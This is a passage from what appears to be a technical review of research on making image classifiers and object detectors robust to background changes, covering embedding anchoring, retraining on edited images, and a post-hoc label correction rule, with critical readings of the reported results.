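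The main results also don't show whether accuracy falls when objects are in their usual places. On the version of Waterbirds whose training set includes some birds on unusual backgrounds, overall accuracy rose from 93.6% to about 95%. But half of the test birds are on unusual backgrounds, so gains on those could hide a loss on the others.

### Making the embedding ignore the background

Zaazou and Thomas alter the embedding before anyone trains a classifier on it. Their method relies on the near-additive structure described above. Suppose a dog contributes (4, 1) to a two-number embedding, and three backgrounds contribute (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (0, −2). The three composites have embeddings (5, 1), (3, 3) and (4, −1), which average to (4, 1), the dog's contribution.

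Real backgrounds do not cancel out exactly. Averaging leaves mostly a typical background that is the same for every object, so it doesn't help tell objects apart. It also leaves a random remainder, whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of backgrounds. The researchers call the average an *anchor* and retrain the network so that each object's embedding matches its anchor whatever the background.

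To find out whether the extra pictures alone would have been enough, they gave a control network the same composites and the same amount of computation, but trained it to predict labels in the ordinary way. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's embeddings, using only birds on their usual backgrounds:

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 24.5% | 21.9% |
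| Control with the same composites | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Trained towards anchors | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The composites account for most of the improvement, and the anchors add another 16 to 20 points. In a second task, models classified people as men or women in stereotyped settings. With SigLIP 2, the control matched the anchor method when 5% of the training pictures broke the stereotype, but fell about 12 points behind when none did.

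One variant of the method replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one for landbirds and one for waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on composites like those in training, but fell sharply on real photographs, to 11.7% in one case. Testing only on composites would have made this variant look nearly as good as the full method.

The full method did improve accuracy on real photographs. On two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, the collection of easy and hard animal photographs described earlier, it raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points. On vehicle photographs, it raised worst-group accuracy for telling cars from trucks by 30 points, although the training composites contained no trucks. The network had apparently learned to ignore the surroundings of vehicles in general.

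The training makes CLIP much worse at recognising scenes. Zaazou and Thomas tested the model on 24 kinds of place and building before and after the training. Accuracy fell from 93% to 0% on classrooms, from 92% to 1% on canyons and from 81% to 1% on oceans. It fell less on igloos, from 93% to 81%. Across all 24 kinds, the published figures average about 89% before the training and 27% after. The researchers therefore recommend the method for tasks where only the object matters, such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures, and advise against it where the surroundings carry information.

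The effect is also fragile. Retraining the whole network on birds in their usual places made its worst-group accuracy drop sharply again. To keep the benefit, users have to leave the network unchanged and train only a classifier on top of it.

### Retraining detectors

In an early attempt, Wang and Su retrained a detector on images that had caused errors in their MetaOD tests. Its average precision rose modestly, from a very low 9.3 to 10.5.

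Zlotnikov and colleagues took a similar approach with YOLO26M, adding about 11,000 edited pictures to COCO's 118,000 training photographs. They used a different kind of edit for each version of the detector, and every version improved on 990 unedited photographs. Average precision rose from 0.877 to 0.899 for the version trained on pictures with new backgrounds, and to 0.904 for the one trained on pictures with blurry noise as the background.

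The paper also reports 9% to 22% fewer missed objects. But in every row of the published results, the misses per image equal exactly 1 minus the average precision, so the two figures are not separate evidence. The retrained detectors returned 22% to 36% more boxes, and the published results do not include how many of these were false alarms. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

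To see whether the benefit carries over to other edits, the researchers tested each version on five kinds of edited picture. The scores are the share of its usual average precision that a detector keeps:

| Pictures added in training | New backgrounds | Object shrunk | Enlarged | Rotated | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 | 0.815 | 1.098 | 0.594 | 0.981 |
| New backgrounds | 0.385 | 0.849 | 1.051 | 0.635 | 0.983 |
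| Rotated objects | 0.348 | 0.831 | 1.057 | 0.823 | 1.021 |

Training on rotated objects helped a lot with rotated objects and hardly at all with new backgrounds. Training on new backgrounds helped only slightly even with new backgrounds, which came from scenes that the detector had not seen in training. Plain colours, gradients and noise raised that score by about 0.01. (The scores in the first column are far below those in the main test, where the same detector lost only 7% of its average precision, so the two tests are not directly comparable.)

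Zlotnikov and colleagues nevertheless call background swapping the best preparation for other edits, reporting a gain of 11.3 points. That figure compares the retrained detector's average over four edits with the original detector's average over those four plus the very difficult new-background test. Over the same four edits, the retrained detector averages 0.880 and the original 0.872, a gain of about 0.8 points.

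Li and colleagues change the training objective as well as the pictures, for open-vocabulary detectors. They cut out objects with segmentation software and place them on generated landscapes, skies and seasonal scenes. Each training batch shows the same objects on several backgrounds. For every object, the software computes an average feature *f* (a list of numbers from inside the network) and adds a penalty to the usual training error:

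−log [exp(sim(*f*, *c*)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*f*, *f*′)/τ)]

Here *c* is the average feature of the object's category, sim is the cosine, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the features *f*′ in the batch. The penalty falls when an object's feature moves closer to its category's average. Without the denominator, the network could minimize the penalty by giving every object the same feature. The denominator grows when features of different categories resemble each other, which raises the penalty. A similar penalty applies to the features of the text.

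The method raised average precision over earlier approaches by 14.9 points on the original D³ benchmark and by 16.3 on the OmniLabel benchmark, so accuracy on unedited pictures evidently did not suffer. But replacing the backgrounds of D³ had lowered the original detectors' scores by only about 3 points, so most of the gain probably comes from something other than stability, such as the additional training pictures and categories.

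The new detectors did about as well on D³ with replaced backgrounds as on the original pictures. The replacement scenes were of the same kinds as those in training, so this is good evidence that the training worked as intended, but weaker evidence that the detectors would work in other kinds of scenes, such as an office or a street.

### Correcting the answer afterwards

Another approach is to correct the network's output without changing the network. Bersch and colleagues tried this on the "found but lost" errors described earlier, which they define as wrong answers where at least 20 of the 196 patches support the right label.

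ViT-B/16 makes its prediction from a summary token that gathers information from the patches. When the prediction is correct and the object dominates the picture, an average of 142 patches support the object's label by the end, compared with about 54 in "found but lost" errors. In these errors, the patches' support for the object's label keeps growing in the last layer, while the summary token moves away from that label.

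The patches that support the right label also tend to sit close together, whereas those that support the wrong one are scattered. The researchers measure this spread as the patches' average distance from their common centre. Four patches in a two-by-two block are each 0.7 patch widths from the centre, while four patches centred on the corners of a square eight patch widths across are each 5.7 away.

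Their rule replaces the top label with the runner-up if three conditions hold. The runner-up's patches must be more compact by at least one patch width, the two labels' logits must differ by less than 1, and the labels must not be closely related. The last condition prevents swaps between similar labels, such as two breeds of dog, and it roughly halved the number of correct answers that the rule made wrong.

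The rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the composites used to develop it. It gained 0.9 to 1.9 points when applied unchanged to four other transformers, and these gains are a better guide to how it would perform elsewhere. On the smallest of the four, ViT-S/16, the rule changed more correct answers to wrong ones than it recovered "found but lost" answers, so the net gain came from other errors it happened to correct.

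The researchers present the rule as a way to study these errors, not as a tool for everyday use, and they did not test it on unedited photographs. It could make results worse there, because in about a third of the clearest correct answers, the runner-up's patches are also more compact than the top answer's. In those cases, only the rule's other two conditions keep it from replacing a right answer with a wrong one.
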